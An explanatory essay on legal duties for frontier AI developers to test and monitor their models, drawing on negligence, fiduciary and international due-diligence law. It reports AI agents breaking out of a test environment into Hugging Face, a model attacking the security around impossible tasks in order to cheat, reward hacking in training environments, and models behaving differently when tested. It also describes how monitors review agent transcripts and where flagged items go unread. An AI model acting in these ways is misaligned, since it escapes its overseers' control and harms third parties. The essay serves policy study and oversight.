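# Proportionate obligations on AI developers to build and diligently use evaluation and monitoring capacity

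## What evaluation and monitoring capacity consists of, and the argument for requiring it

A proportionate obligation to evaluate and monitor AI models would legally require the companies that build the most powerful ones to invest in the capacity to test and monitor them, on a scale that fits the risk and the company's resources, and to use that capacity with care. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have already made parts of this duty law, in statutes summarised by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The general law of negligence also covers AI companies. It remains unsettled how far the duty reaches and whether a rich company owes more than a poor one. The question became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that,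 weeks earlier, a monitoring tool had raised an alert and on-call staff had let the test continue.

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Evaluation means testing a model to learn what it can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. Monitoring means watching how a model behaves and how people use it, inside the company or after release, to detect harm or misconduct. Capacity is whatever a company needs to do both and to respond to what it finds.

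### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of developing a general-purpose model. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on huge amounts of text, images and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model, often by rewarding good outputs, and developers typically alternate between rounds of this training and rounds of tests. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, web access and filters against harmful requests. After deploying it, they continue to monitor and update it. In practice the stages overlap, and a company's own staff may use a model before customers do, so testing and monitoring need to start before release.

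OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives an unusually full account of this work for one model and explains why OpenAI judged the model safe to release. OpenAI first ran capability tests, which measure what a model can do, to find out whether Astra had reached the level of hacking skill that OpenAI's safety framework labels "Critical". (A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks.) Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found flaws in both and chained them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

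Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections withstand attempts to bypass them. They are usually done by red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also tested how the models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. It gave them extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the security systems around the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried it.

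Monitoring starts inside the company, where developers increasingly hand their own research to agents, which are models that use tools to pursue a goal with little human help. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes how companies monitor these agents. After the agents have acted, a second model, the monitor, checks transcripts of what they did and flags anything suspicious. A human reviewer then judges whether the flagged activity is a real concern and decides what to do. To test the monitor, OpenAI and Anthropic write fake transcripts that contain the kind of sabotage they fear, and see whether the monitor flags them. GovAI considers the published results too limited for an outsider to judge the whole process. Anthropic, for example, reports how many fakes its monitors flag, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript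 before any person reads it.

Developers need to monitor customer traffic both for people who misuse the model and for a model that exceeds what its user authorised. For Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers (small models that sort text into categories) to catch signs of hacking, and applies stricter limits to accounts that it rates as higher risk. Other classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions, and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. OpenAI warns that these checks will sometimes halt legitimate work, including that of people who look for security flaws in order to fix them.

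Incident response is the work people do after a test or monitor detects a problem. OpenAI has a round-the-clock programme to investigate new ways of getting past its safeguards. A response can also affect training. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back one large run until August 28, when new safety and security requirements were in place.

### The parts of capacity

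The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, lists what evaluators need. According to METR's summary, they should have adequate staff, engineering support and computing power, as well as information such as the training data and earlier test results. They also need deep access to the model, which may include its internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days to work before release.

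Each item has a practical reason behind it. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, so a tester who sees only the refusal learns little about the danger. Compute matters because developers run some evaluations many thousands of times, using chips that could otherwise train the next model. Shortages are also hard to see from outside. A red team may find nothing because it lacked access or resources, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions against treating an absence of identified risks as a sign that the risks are low.

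Access is hardest for outsiders to secure. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. This was more access than evaluators had obtained before. Yet any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected some of its judgement calls.

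Capacity also includes tools, namely sealed test environments, monitors and logs. And somebody must have the authority to stop a run or delay a release when the evidence warrants it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for outside assessors to work inside developers, comes close to asking for such authority. It recommends clear responsibility for reviewing findings and escalation routes for serious concerns that stay unresolved.

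A shortage of one part of this capacity can keep the others from working, as happened at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. The company trains its models partly in practice environments, where a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Some environments had faults that let the model collect the reward by cheating, and Anthropic has found that training on such environments contributes disproportionately to misconduct elsewhere. It had the tools, compute and access to run an automated review of every environment, but not enough human attention to handle the results. A person had to rule on each flag, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the faults began to outpace the company's ability to filter or fix them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. A better detector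 would only have added to the flags awaiting review. Anthropic instead used its authority to freeze all changes to its production environments for about a month in April, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for problems.

### The legal terms

The AI policy organisation Fathom defines a duty of care as a legal obligation to avoid causing foreseeable harm to someone else. A driver owes this duty even to cyclists he has never met. The standard of care is the level of precaution the law expects of someone who owes the duty. The driver owes the duty in any weather, but the standard requires him to slow down in fog. A defendant who causes injury by falling below the standard is negligent and may have to pay compensation. Standards for AI are still developing. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of experts on English law and technology,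 expects them to depend heavily on the facts of each case and on a company's place in the supply chain.

Due diligence requires reasonable efforts to prevent harm, but it doesn't require those efforts to succeed. (In business, the phrase usually means only the checks a buyer makes before a purchase.) A landlord who has the boiler serviced every year and promptly repairs any faults the engineer finds has shown due diligence, even if the boiler later fails.

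Lawyers draw a related distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result. A doctor has an obligation of conduct because she must treat the patient with proper skill but does not promise a cure. A courier who undertakes to deliver a parcel by Friday has an obligation of result, and he breaches it if the parcel arrives late, however hard he tried. A duty to evaluate and monitor is mainly an obligation of conduct. A developer that tested well, watched closely and acted promptly would have met it even if its model did harm. Doing none of these things would breach the duty even if nothing went wrong, although under negligence law nobody could sue for compensation until someone had suffered an injury.

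### The argument in four premises

The case for the obligation runs as follows.

1. Whoever creates a serious risk to others must take reasonable care to prevent harm.
2. With a frontier model, reasonable care needs information that only evaluation and monitoring supply.
3. How much capacity is reasonable depends on the risk and on the developer's means.
4. Capacity that is not used diligently does not discharge the duty.

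Frontier developers must therefore build evaluation and monitoring capacity in proportion to the risk and their resources, use it where the risk lies, review the results, and act on them in time.

The first premise has the firmest legal footing. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, places a general duty of reasonable care on everyone. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argue that this duty already binds AI developers. In their example, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes through a hole in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. The company could plausibly be liable to the owners, even though it has no contract with them. But there is little if any case law on general-purpose models, and courts might decline to hold a developer responsible for what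 a stranger does with its model, as some have declined to hold gun manufacturers responsible for shootings.

Premise 2 is a claim about the technology. Nobody can work out from a frontier model's design what it will be able to do, the way an engineer can work out from drawings how much weight a bridge will bear, because the model's inner workings remain poorly understood and its abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. The people at risk cannot find out for themselves either, since users have no access to a developer's training data, evaluation procedures or monitoring infrastructure, as Lange (2026) points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*. The law already penalises a lack of monitoring in at least one other industry. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that when Australian authorities took action against the bank Westpac and the casino company Crown, the contravention was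 the absence of adequate automated systems itself. A difficulty for this premise is the quality of the information that evaluations provide, since results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict real-world risk, and models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

The third premise ties obligations to both risk and the developer's means, which do not always rise together. The link to risk is familiar from negligence law. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that the central question in negligence cases is often whether reasonable actors should have anticipated the type of risk and taken proportionate steps against it. The link to means is harder to justify, although it has an intuitive appeal when a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars building a leading system from scratch objects that testing is expensive. But a poor developer's model may injure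 people as badly as a rich one's.

For the fourth premise, *Operational Agency* (2026) draws on an old tugboat case, which held that once radio receivers were available, tug operators had a duty to listen for weather warnings, whatever the custom of the industry. The paper argues that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments likewise has a duty to act on them. The analogy is a little loose, because the tug operators were at fault for lacking a working radio, whereas a developer with logs already has the means to learn of danger. If anything, that makes the developer's position worse. For instance, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for eleven months did not run them on its contractors' conversations. However, a rule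 that comes down hardest on ignored warnings gives developers a reason not to look for them. Ketan Ramakrishnan, whose 2026 article The ALI Adviser summarises, expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating the risks that society relies on them to discover.

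## Whether a developer must find out what its models can do

In negligence law, a developer usually can't escape liability by not knowing what its model could do, so the threat of liability discourages testing less than it otherwise would. Liability depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated harm of that kind, even if the defendant did not. Courts treat what a party should have found out, called constructive knowledge, much like actual knowledge. For example, when a customer slips on a supermarket floor that has been wet for two hours, the shop can't defend itself by proving that nobody had checked the floor.

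### What a developer should have known

A well-known example is *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp* (1973), an asbestos case decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. Clarence Borel worked with industrial insulation from 1936 to 1969. He knew that the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed that it dissolved in the lungs. He died of asbestos-related disease before the trial. The court upheld the jury's verdict against the manufacturers. According to a summary in the legal publication ELR, the manufacturers had not tested their products for harmful effects and had ignored research on asbestos that had been public for more than thirty years.

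The medical evidence in *Borel* also shows how a test can mislead. In 1945, researchers surveyed insulation workers in US Navy shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and doctors usually can't diagnose asbestosis until ten to twenty years after the first exposure. A developer that tests a chatbot only in short conversations could make the same mistake about harms that build up over months.

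The law limits what manufacturers have to know. In the California Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), an electrician who had worked around asbestos in a naval shipyard sued the asbestos manufacturers for failing to warn him. The court ruled that the manufacturers could defend themselves with evidence that nobody could have known of the risk, given the science of the time. It reasoned that without this defence, a manufacturer would in effect become the insurer of everyone who used its product.

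*Borel* and *Anderson* both concerned strict liability, under which a manufacturer may have to pay without proof of carelessness, so they are only indirect guides to negligence. Someone suing in negligence must also show that a reasonable company would have looked for the danger. Still, the distinction between knowable and unknowable risks applies fairly easily to AI. A model's ability to hack was a knowable risk if an existing test would have revealed it, but the developer has a much better defence if no existing method would have done so.

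How much a company should know also depends on its expertise. *A Review of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin* quotes section 12 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American tort law. Under that section, skills or knowledge beyond those of most people are "circumstances to be taken into account" in judging whether someone acted with reasonable care. The standard is the same for everyone, but a reasonable person uses what he knows. A lorry driver therefore has to apply the training he needed for his commercial licence and anything he knows beyond it.

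Section 12 covers only knowledge that people already have and does not by itself oblige them to acquire more. However, a frontier developer already knows that models can develop abilities nobody planned. A reasonable person who knew this would test a model before releasing it, just as a chemist who knows that a mixture sometimes explodes would start with a very small amount. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many AI experts have publicly warned of serious misuse and many frontier companies acknowledge the possibility, which makes it harder for a developer to persuade a court that the misuse was unforeseeable.

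Choi (2024) argues in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts should examine the conduct of the people who build AI. Much of the law and scholarship focuses on the technology instead. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the oversight a model needs depends partly on the computing power used to train it. Choi thinks this focus lets engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause others. In a negligence case, a court would instead examine how carefully they designed, tested, deployed and maintained the system.

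On this approach, a court would expect anyone who builds a model, whether a paid expert or an unpaid hobbyist, to know what a reasonably prudent builder would know. Ignorance of a common technique would be no excuse. But developers would not have to adopt research that was not yet well established in practice, so a court could excuse a developer for missing a danger that only a new, experimental method would have revealed.

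AI evaluation has few settled methods. Choi notes that the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, reported a lack of consensus on how to measure AI risks reliably. He suggests that courts might therefore do better to judge developers by the customs of their profession, as they judge doctors. That standard would leave room for competent experts to disagree, but it would do little to protect a developer that had not tested at all.

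### Why negligence suits these models

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main form of tort liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models that frontier systems run on. Most legal scholars who write about AI want to replace it, often with strict liability or products liability, the special rules for defective goods. Ramakrishnan's main reply is that foundation models do too many things, and can cause harm in too many ways, for specialised rules to cover.

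Internal use is the clearest case, because products liability applies only when a company sells or distributes a product. Some of the most serious risks may arise before then. Suppose that a developer keeps a model to itself and uses it as a sales agent on online message boards. A man there has psychotic delusions about his brother, the model encourages them, and the man attacks his brother. The injured brother has no products liability claim, because the developer has not sold or distributed the model, but he has a negligence claim if the risk was foreseeable and the developer failed to take reasonable care. The break-in at Hugging Face, which Ramakrishnan cites, also came from a model inside a developer's own test environment.

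In a negligence case, jurors also focus on testing and monitoring. In a California case about a defective design, the judge may tell jurors to consider whether a safer alternative design was feasible and what it would have cost. This makes little sense if the complaint is that the developer failed to discover a dangerous tendency, since nobody designed that tendency. It emerged from automated trial and error during training. If employees fail to review suspicious activity that a monitor has flagged, there may be nothing wrong with the model's design. The standard negligence instruction avoids the problem because it tells jurors to consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

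Negligence law, however, protects people mainly against physical injury and property damage, and only in narrow circumstances against purely financial or emotional harm. If a company carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim against it. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. Until they do, negligence law gives developers much less reason to find out whether their models commit fraud than whether they cause deaths.

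Someone who sues over a failure to test must also prove that testing would have prevented the injury. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil expects this to defeat many claims, because it is hard to trace a harmful output to a missing test. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crew member who had fallen overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The defendant had to pay full damages, even though nobody could show that a rescue attempt would have saved the crew member.

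AI cases may be easier than that one because an expert can run the missing test years later if the developer has kept a copy of the model. Nobody could go back and search the sea. It would still be uncertain what the developer would have done with the result of the test.

### Behaviour that nobody predicted

Weil also objects that some failures come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent. He argues that a negligence claim then fails, because a court cannot identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. *Operational Agency* raises the related concern that the independence of AI agents obscures what the people behind them could have foreseen.

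The objection is weaker than it seems because, as Choi explains, the exact way an injury came about does not matter if the developer should have foreseen its general nature. A developer might not know which flaw its agent would use to escape from a test environment, or which company's computers it would then attack. It could still foresee that an agent with strong hacking skills might get out and damage somebody's systems.

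Ramakrishnan adds that going ahead despite the uncertainty can itself be careless. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision, *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which the court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The company can't excuse itself by showing that it couldn't have made the drug safer, since it could have kept the drug off the market. Likewise, a developer that can't predict how a model will behave can delay its release, restrict access or decide not to release it. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would risk punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, if it told a jury that it had released a dangerous model because it had no way of reducing the danger.

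AI companies also seem to recognise how it would sound to argue that a model's dangerous misbehaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had answered a complaint that way. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in 2025, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a teenager to kill himself. OpenAI answered that it had tested its model GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. That defence makes the quality of the testing one of the main issues in the case. A California law also stops defendants from pleading an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability.

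Some harms will remain unforeseeable. Choi thinks that developers can argue this more strongly when somebody else has retrained the model and it behaves very differently as a result. Foreseeability is also a pliable concept, according to Van der Merwe and colleagues, who say that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay. But nobody can deduce a model's behaviour from its design, and that seems only to strengthen the case for testing it.

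### An obligation to know before anyone is hurt

A negligence claim cannot be brought until someone has been injured. Lange, a philosopher in Munich, argues that developers of AI assistants are fiduciaries and so owe their users a stricter duty. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has power over someone else's interests and must use it for that person's benefit.

The argument starts from the developer's control over how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes in a conversation. The developer can change any of these later. Users can't see inside the company, so they are vulnerable to its decisions. Over months of use, they also come to rely on the developer as they confide in the assistant, customise it and build their routines around it.

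Lange accepts that control over another person's interests does not by itself make someone a fiduciary. Employers, for example, have plenty of control over their employees but are not their fiduciaries. A fiduciary must also make an express or implied commitment to act in the other person's interest, and that person must reasonably rely on it. Lange thinks developers make this commitment through design, because an assistant built for advice or companionship seems attentive and concerned for the user, and so invites the user's trust. Fiduciary law can hold a company to such a commitment even if its terms of service disclaim it.

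A fiduciary's duty of care includes a duty to investigate, so that she knows enough to recognise when she should act. On this view, a trustee who never looks at the accounts is in breach even if the investments do well. Lange applies the same reasoning to users who slide into delusion, or become dependent on a chatbot, over weeks or months. These users may not notice the change, and any single exchange may look harmless, but the pattern can be visible in the developer's data across many conversations. Researchers have found some of these patterns in large collections of chat logs. A developer that could detect such a pattern but doesn't is therefore in breach, even if no one is harmed.

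The developer only has to do what is reasonable, but Lange would not let it decide what that is. If it says that some kind of monitoring is impossible or too expensive, independent reviewers should be able to examine its training data, monitoring systems and cost estimates, and publish what they find. A developer that makes this claim without submitting it to such a review has not met the standard.

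The undertaking is probably the weakest step. Plenty of businesses are friendly to their customers, and a friendly manner is not obviously a promise to put the user's interests first. Applying the fiduciary label to technology companies has also long been disputed. Lange cites the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, who have criticised proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries. They object that the platforms have built-in conflicts of interest, that such duties are hard to enforce at scale, and that the label could displace stronger regulation.

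Lange responds with a narrower claim, which covers only assistants that people use over long periods and concerns how companies should organise themselves rather than what individual users could win in court. Choi raises a more practical doubt about whether a fiduciary's duty of loyalty would change what AI developers do at work. Lange's duty to investigate is at least fairly specific about what they would have to do. It calls for monitoring across the user population, alert thresholds that catch slow deterioration as well as sudden crises, written procedures for intervening, and outside review.

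Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only some of the people whom AI puts at risk. It would normally apply to a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, but not necessarily to a model that people download and run themselves. It also does not protect strangers, such as a patient who has never used the model or relied on its developer, but whose hospital loses its computer systems in an AI-assisted attack. Lange's account therefore gives developers no reason to test for hacking or bioweapons skills on behalf of the public, and a duty to do so must come from negligence law or statute.

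### The cost to users' privacy

Lange acknowledges that an obligation to know also gives the developer power over users, because the developer has to observe them more closely to notice what they can't. Someone who tells a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage may well prefer that the company not look for patterns in those conversations, even to protect users.

This objection applies to some monitoring but hardly to testing. A developer can measure a model's hacking skills, or search its own agents' transcripts for sabotage, without reading any customer's messages. Monitoring for gradual harm to users is harder to reconcile with privacy. Statistics on all users may be enough to show that a new version of an assistant is making delusions worse, but to help a particular person, the developer eventually has to know which account is affected.

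A developer might also build a system in which it can't see harmful patterns and then say that it did so to protect its users' privacy. For Lange, such a design legitimately limits what the developer has to know if the developer chose it to protect privacy, but is an evasion if the developer chose it to avoid knowing. Documented procedures would allow outsiders to review those reasons, but companies often have several reasons at once and can write down the respectable one. It may be more useful to check whether the developer looked for a way to detect the harm while protecting privacy. Lange leaves open how the duty should give way to encryption, data minimisation and user consent.

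### The incentive not to test

Constructive knowledge makes ignorance a poor defence, but a company may still be better off without test results. Ramakrishnan explains that records of a model's dangers can help an injured person prove that the model caused the harm. They can also show that the company knew of the risk, which exposes it to punitive damages. Lawyers know this problem from toxic substance cases. Regulators can require makers of many other dangerous products to run tests, or penalise them for hiding hazards, but Ramakrishnan considers the oversight of foundation models weak.

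The incentive can affect how a company releases a model. If a hacker uses a model through the developer's servers, the developer may have logs of what happened. But a hacker can run a private copy of a model if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and the victims may never manage to prove which model he used. Publishing the weights is the riskier kind of release, yet it may reduce the developer's risk of liability on this point, although the developer could still be found negligent for choosing it without a good reason.

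One response is to treat wilful blindness as knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they strongly suspect something and deliberately avoid confirming it. This rule would add little to an ordinary negligence claim, where it is enough that the developer should have known. It would matter more for punitive damages, because a company that cancelled a test for fear of the result would be treated the same as one that ran the test and ignored the result. But the plaintiff would have to prove what the company suspected, and a company that is careful about what it writes down may leave little evidence.

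Courts could also make ignorance less useful to developers by changing what an injured person has to prove. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, this alone should be enough for a jury to find the developer careless. The injured person would then depend less on finding incriminating documents in the company's files. The developer would want good testing records to persuade the jury that it had been careful, and one that had never tested its model would have little evidence to offer.

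Legislatures could reward testing directly. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest a rule that investigating and documenting risks counts as evidence of reasonable care. A stronger version is a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it follows certain rules or standards. They are wary of this, because a protected company has less reason to do more than the rules require, and safety practices could stop improving. This risk seems especially high for AI evaluations, which go out of date quickly. For instance, a safe harbour that listed only ExploitBench would have protected OpenAI even if it had stopped testing after Astra's perfect score.

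Another approach is to increase liability for failing to investigate. Ramakrishnan proposes that a developer that wrongfully injures someone should pay extra damages if it did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. A second proposal would add damages if the developer had not hired competent, independent experts to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, directors who had not arranged such investigations could be personally liable. But all of these penalties depend on a successful lawsuit, and if the harm is large enough, the company may be bankrupt by then.

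Ramakrishnan concludes that the law will have to require developers to investigate the risks of their models, and that it will have to give independent parties the power to check that they do so properly. He has changed his mind since 2024, when he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now says they are emerging. Mandatory testing is the most direct answer to the incentive problem, because a company can no longer avoid creating evidence by declining to test. It could still choose easy tests, so the independent checks matter as much as the requirement.

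## The difference between having capacity and using it diligently

A law that makes testing mandatory could still leave well-equipped developers free to ignore the results, so it has to impose two duties. The duty to have capacity requires a developer to maintain enough evaluation and monitoring capacity to normally find serious dangers in its models and be able to respond to them. The duty of diligent use requires the developer to use that capacity where the risk lies, pay attention to the results and act on them in time.

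A developer can comply with one duty and breach the other. Suppose one developer has two people monitoring ten thousand agents. They read every alert they have time for and report their concerns promptly. They are diligent, but the developer has too little monitoring capacity. Another developer employs two hundred people with excellent tools, but its managers don't read their reports. Hiring more people would help the first developer but not the second, because its managers would still leave the reports unread.

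### The distinction in international law

The distinction comes from the law on how states must treat foreigners. In 1992 Riccardo Pisillo Mazzeschi published *The Due Diligence Rule and the Nature of the International Responsibility of States*, which deals with a state's duty to prevent private people from harming foreigners on its territory. He divided this duty in two. A state must always have a legal and administrative apparatus, such as laws, police and courts, that can normally prevent the harm. It must also use that apparatus with the diligence the circumstances require. De Brabandere (2015), in *Host States' Due Diligence Obligations in International Investment Law*, adopts this division and explains that the diligence standard applies only to how the state uses the apparatus.

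De Brabandere cites *Noyes* (1933), which arose after a crowd attacked an American in Panama. The claims commission said that a government is not liable merely because more police on the spot would have prevented an attack. The claimant must show either that the authorities behaved badly on that occasion or that they had generally failed to keep order.

Iran had the capacity to protect the US embassy in Tehran when militants overran it in 1979, but failed to use that capacity. *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government* (Varga, 2020) recounts the International Court of Justice's finding that the Iranian authorities knew their obligations, knew that they urgently needed to act, had the means to do so and completely failed to act. Iran had quickly ended an attack on the same embassy nine months earlier, which helped to show that it had the means.

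A state with little capacity in an area can still be at fault for not using what it has. *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report* (French and Stephens, 2014) describes the *Boyd* case, in which someone attacked an American in Mexico fifty miles from the nearest authorities. The distance helped to persuade the commission that Mexico had not breached its duty to protect him. But it found Mexico at fault because officials made no effort for days to catch the attacker.

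Pisillo Mazzeschi treats the duty to possess an apparatus as closer to an obligation of result. The required result is that the apparatus exists, which a state can achieve even if some crimes still occur. This stricter treatment makes sense because a state largely controls whether it has a police force. Whether the police stop a particular attack depends partly on the attacker, the warning they had and luck, so a court can fairly demand only reasonable efforts to stop it.

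He relied on the *Montijo* arbitration of 1875, which arose after revolutionaries in Panama, then part of Colombia, seized an American-owned steamer. The umpire said a government that promises foreigners protection must find the means to make it effective. If it doesn't, it must compensate them, even if it was not at fault. This rule would be demanding if applied to AI. A developer that released a model with nobody to monitor it could not excuse itself by proving that it had tried hard to recruit monitors, since it could have delayed the release.

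### Objections to the split

*The Characterization of the Obligation to Provide 'Full Protection and Security'*, a book chapter on investment treaties, rejects the idea that a state is strictly liable for failing to create such a system. It quotes the German jurist Heinrich Triepel's 1899 analogy of a merchant who has promised to deliver goods he does not own. The merchant has no separate duty to acquire the goods, and no court would order him to buy them, but he can't defend himself against a claim for non-delivery by saying he never had them. On this view, a state's lack of police is no excuse for failing to protect foreigners, but it is not a breach in itself.

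Varga finds that courts often merge the question of whether a state had the means with the question of whether it used them. The *Alabama* arbitration of 1872 is an early example. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built a warship for the Confederacy. American diplomats warned Britain, but it ordered the ship's detention too late to stop it leaving. Britain also argued that English law had given it no power to interfere with private acts, but the tribunal treated both the delay and the missing legal power as failures of due diligence.

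De Brabandere admits that the duty to have a system for preventing harm is very close to the duty to prevent harm diligently. He also notes that investment tribunals have not ruled on the preventive part of the duty to have a system. The modern awards he relies on mostly concern whether a foreign investor could get a hearing in court. So there is less authority for a strict duty to have preventive capacity than Pisillo Mazzeschi's formula suggests.

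The disagreement mostly affects when others can object to a developer's lack of capacity. If capacity is only something a developer needs in order to prevent harm, as Triepel's analogy implies, nobody can object to its absence until harm occurs. According to Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, a state breaches most duties of prevention only once the harm has happened. But international courts have also recognised duties that a state can breach without any harm occurring, such as the duty to assess a project's environmental risk. Paul Reuter went further in a 1978 debate at the International Law Commission, the UN body that helps to develop international law. He suggested that when a state can define a risk precisely in advance, failing to take proportionate precautions should itself be a breach.

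Reuter's approach suits frontier AI better, because the point of requiring evaluation is to find dangers before they hurt anyone. A legislature can adopt it by making capacity a duty in its own right. But strict liability for having too little would be harsh when experts disagree about how much is enough. The French jurist Pierre-Marie Dupuy wrote in 1977 that a state must equip itself with the minimum administrative apparatus it needs to carry out its obligations. A similar rule for developers could strictly require a few basics, such as logs, a working monitor and someone with the power to stop a model, and require only reasonable care in deciding how much more to build.

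The word "normally" in Pisillo Mazzeschi's formula also matters, because an institution can exist and still be useless. *The standard of ‘due diligence’ as a result of interchange between LOAC*, an article on the law of armed conflict (LOAC), describes a separate idea, the "operational diligence of institutions", which requires a state's institutions to function well enough to achieve their purpose, for example by investigating deaths effectively. A monitor that never went offline would still fail this test if it could not process the language that half of a model's users write in.

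The due diligence required of states is an imperfect analogy for the obligations of AI developers. Due diligence classically concerns harm by people outside the government, such as rioters or rebels, while a state answers directly for what its own officials do. That fits a developer whose customers misuse its model better than one whose model causes harm without being misused. However, Besson says the source of the danger can also be a technical installation under the state's control, which is closer to a model running in a developer's own data centre.

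### Company directors and prosecutors

Delaware law makes a similar distinction for directors of companies incorporated there, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Caremark* (1996), shareholders sued the directors of a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims and charges over matters including illegal payments to doctors. The judge approved a settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for reporting problems to them. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and identified two ways to break it. Directors can utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or they can set up a system and then consciously fail to oversee it, which prevents them from learning about problems that need their attention.

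The directors in *Stone* were not liable for bank employees' failure to report suspicious transactions, even though the bank had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because of it. The bank had a reasonable reporting system, and the shareholders could not point to warnings that the directors had ignored.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an example of the first kind of failure, which is having no monitoring system. Three people died in a listeria outbreak linked to the ice cream maker Blue Bell. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board's minutes showed no discussion of them. Blue Bell replied that it had sanitation manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case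 proceed because the manuals and inspections did not amount to a system for informing the board about a "mission critical" risk. An AI company with a large safety team could have the same problem if the team's findings never reached the directors.

A case against the drug company Clovis Oncology, also in 2019, involved the second kind of failure. Shareholders alleged that the board had done nothing after receiving reports showing that managers were exaggerating trial results for the company's most important drug. A Delaware judge allowed that claim to go ahead too.

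These cases are only a limited guide to what AI developers owe the public. The shareholders must prove bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough. International due diligence is stricter. A report from Roma Tre University (2025) explains that it covers risks a state ought to have known about, not only those it knew about.

Also, the directors owe this duty to the company, not to the people its products injure. Shareholders usually bring these claims on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records, the hospital could not use *Caremark* to recover its losses.

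Delaware courts do not look closely at whether a reporting system is good enough, so a board with a mediocre one will usually avoid liability. They are also more willing to hear claims that directors ignored lawbreaking than claims that they misjudged a business risk. This was partly why a Delaware judge in 2009 dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had overlooked signs of trouble in the mortgage market. A statute requiring AI companies to monitor their models would therefore also make it easier for shareholders to sue directors who neglected monitoring.

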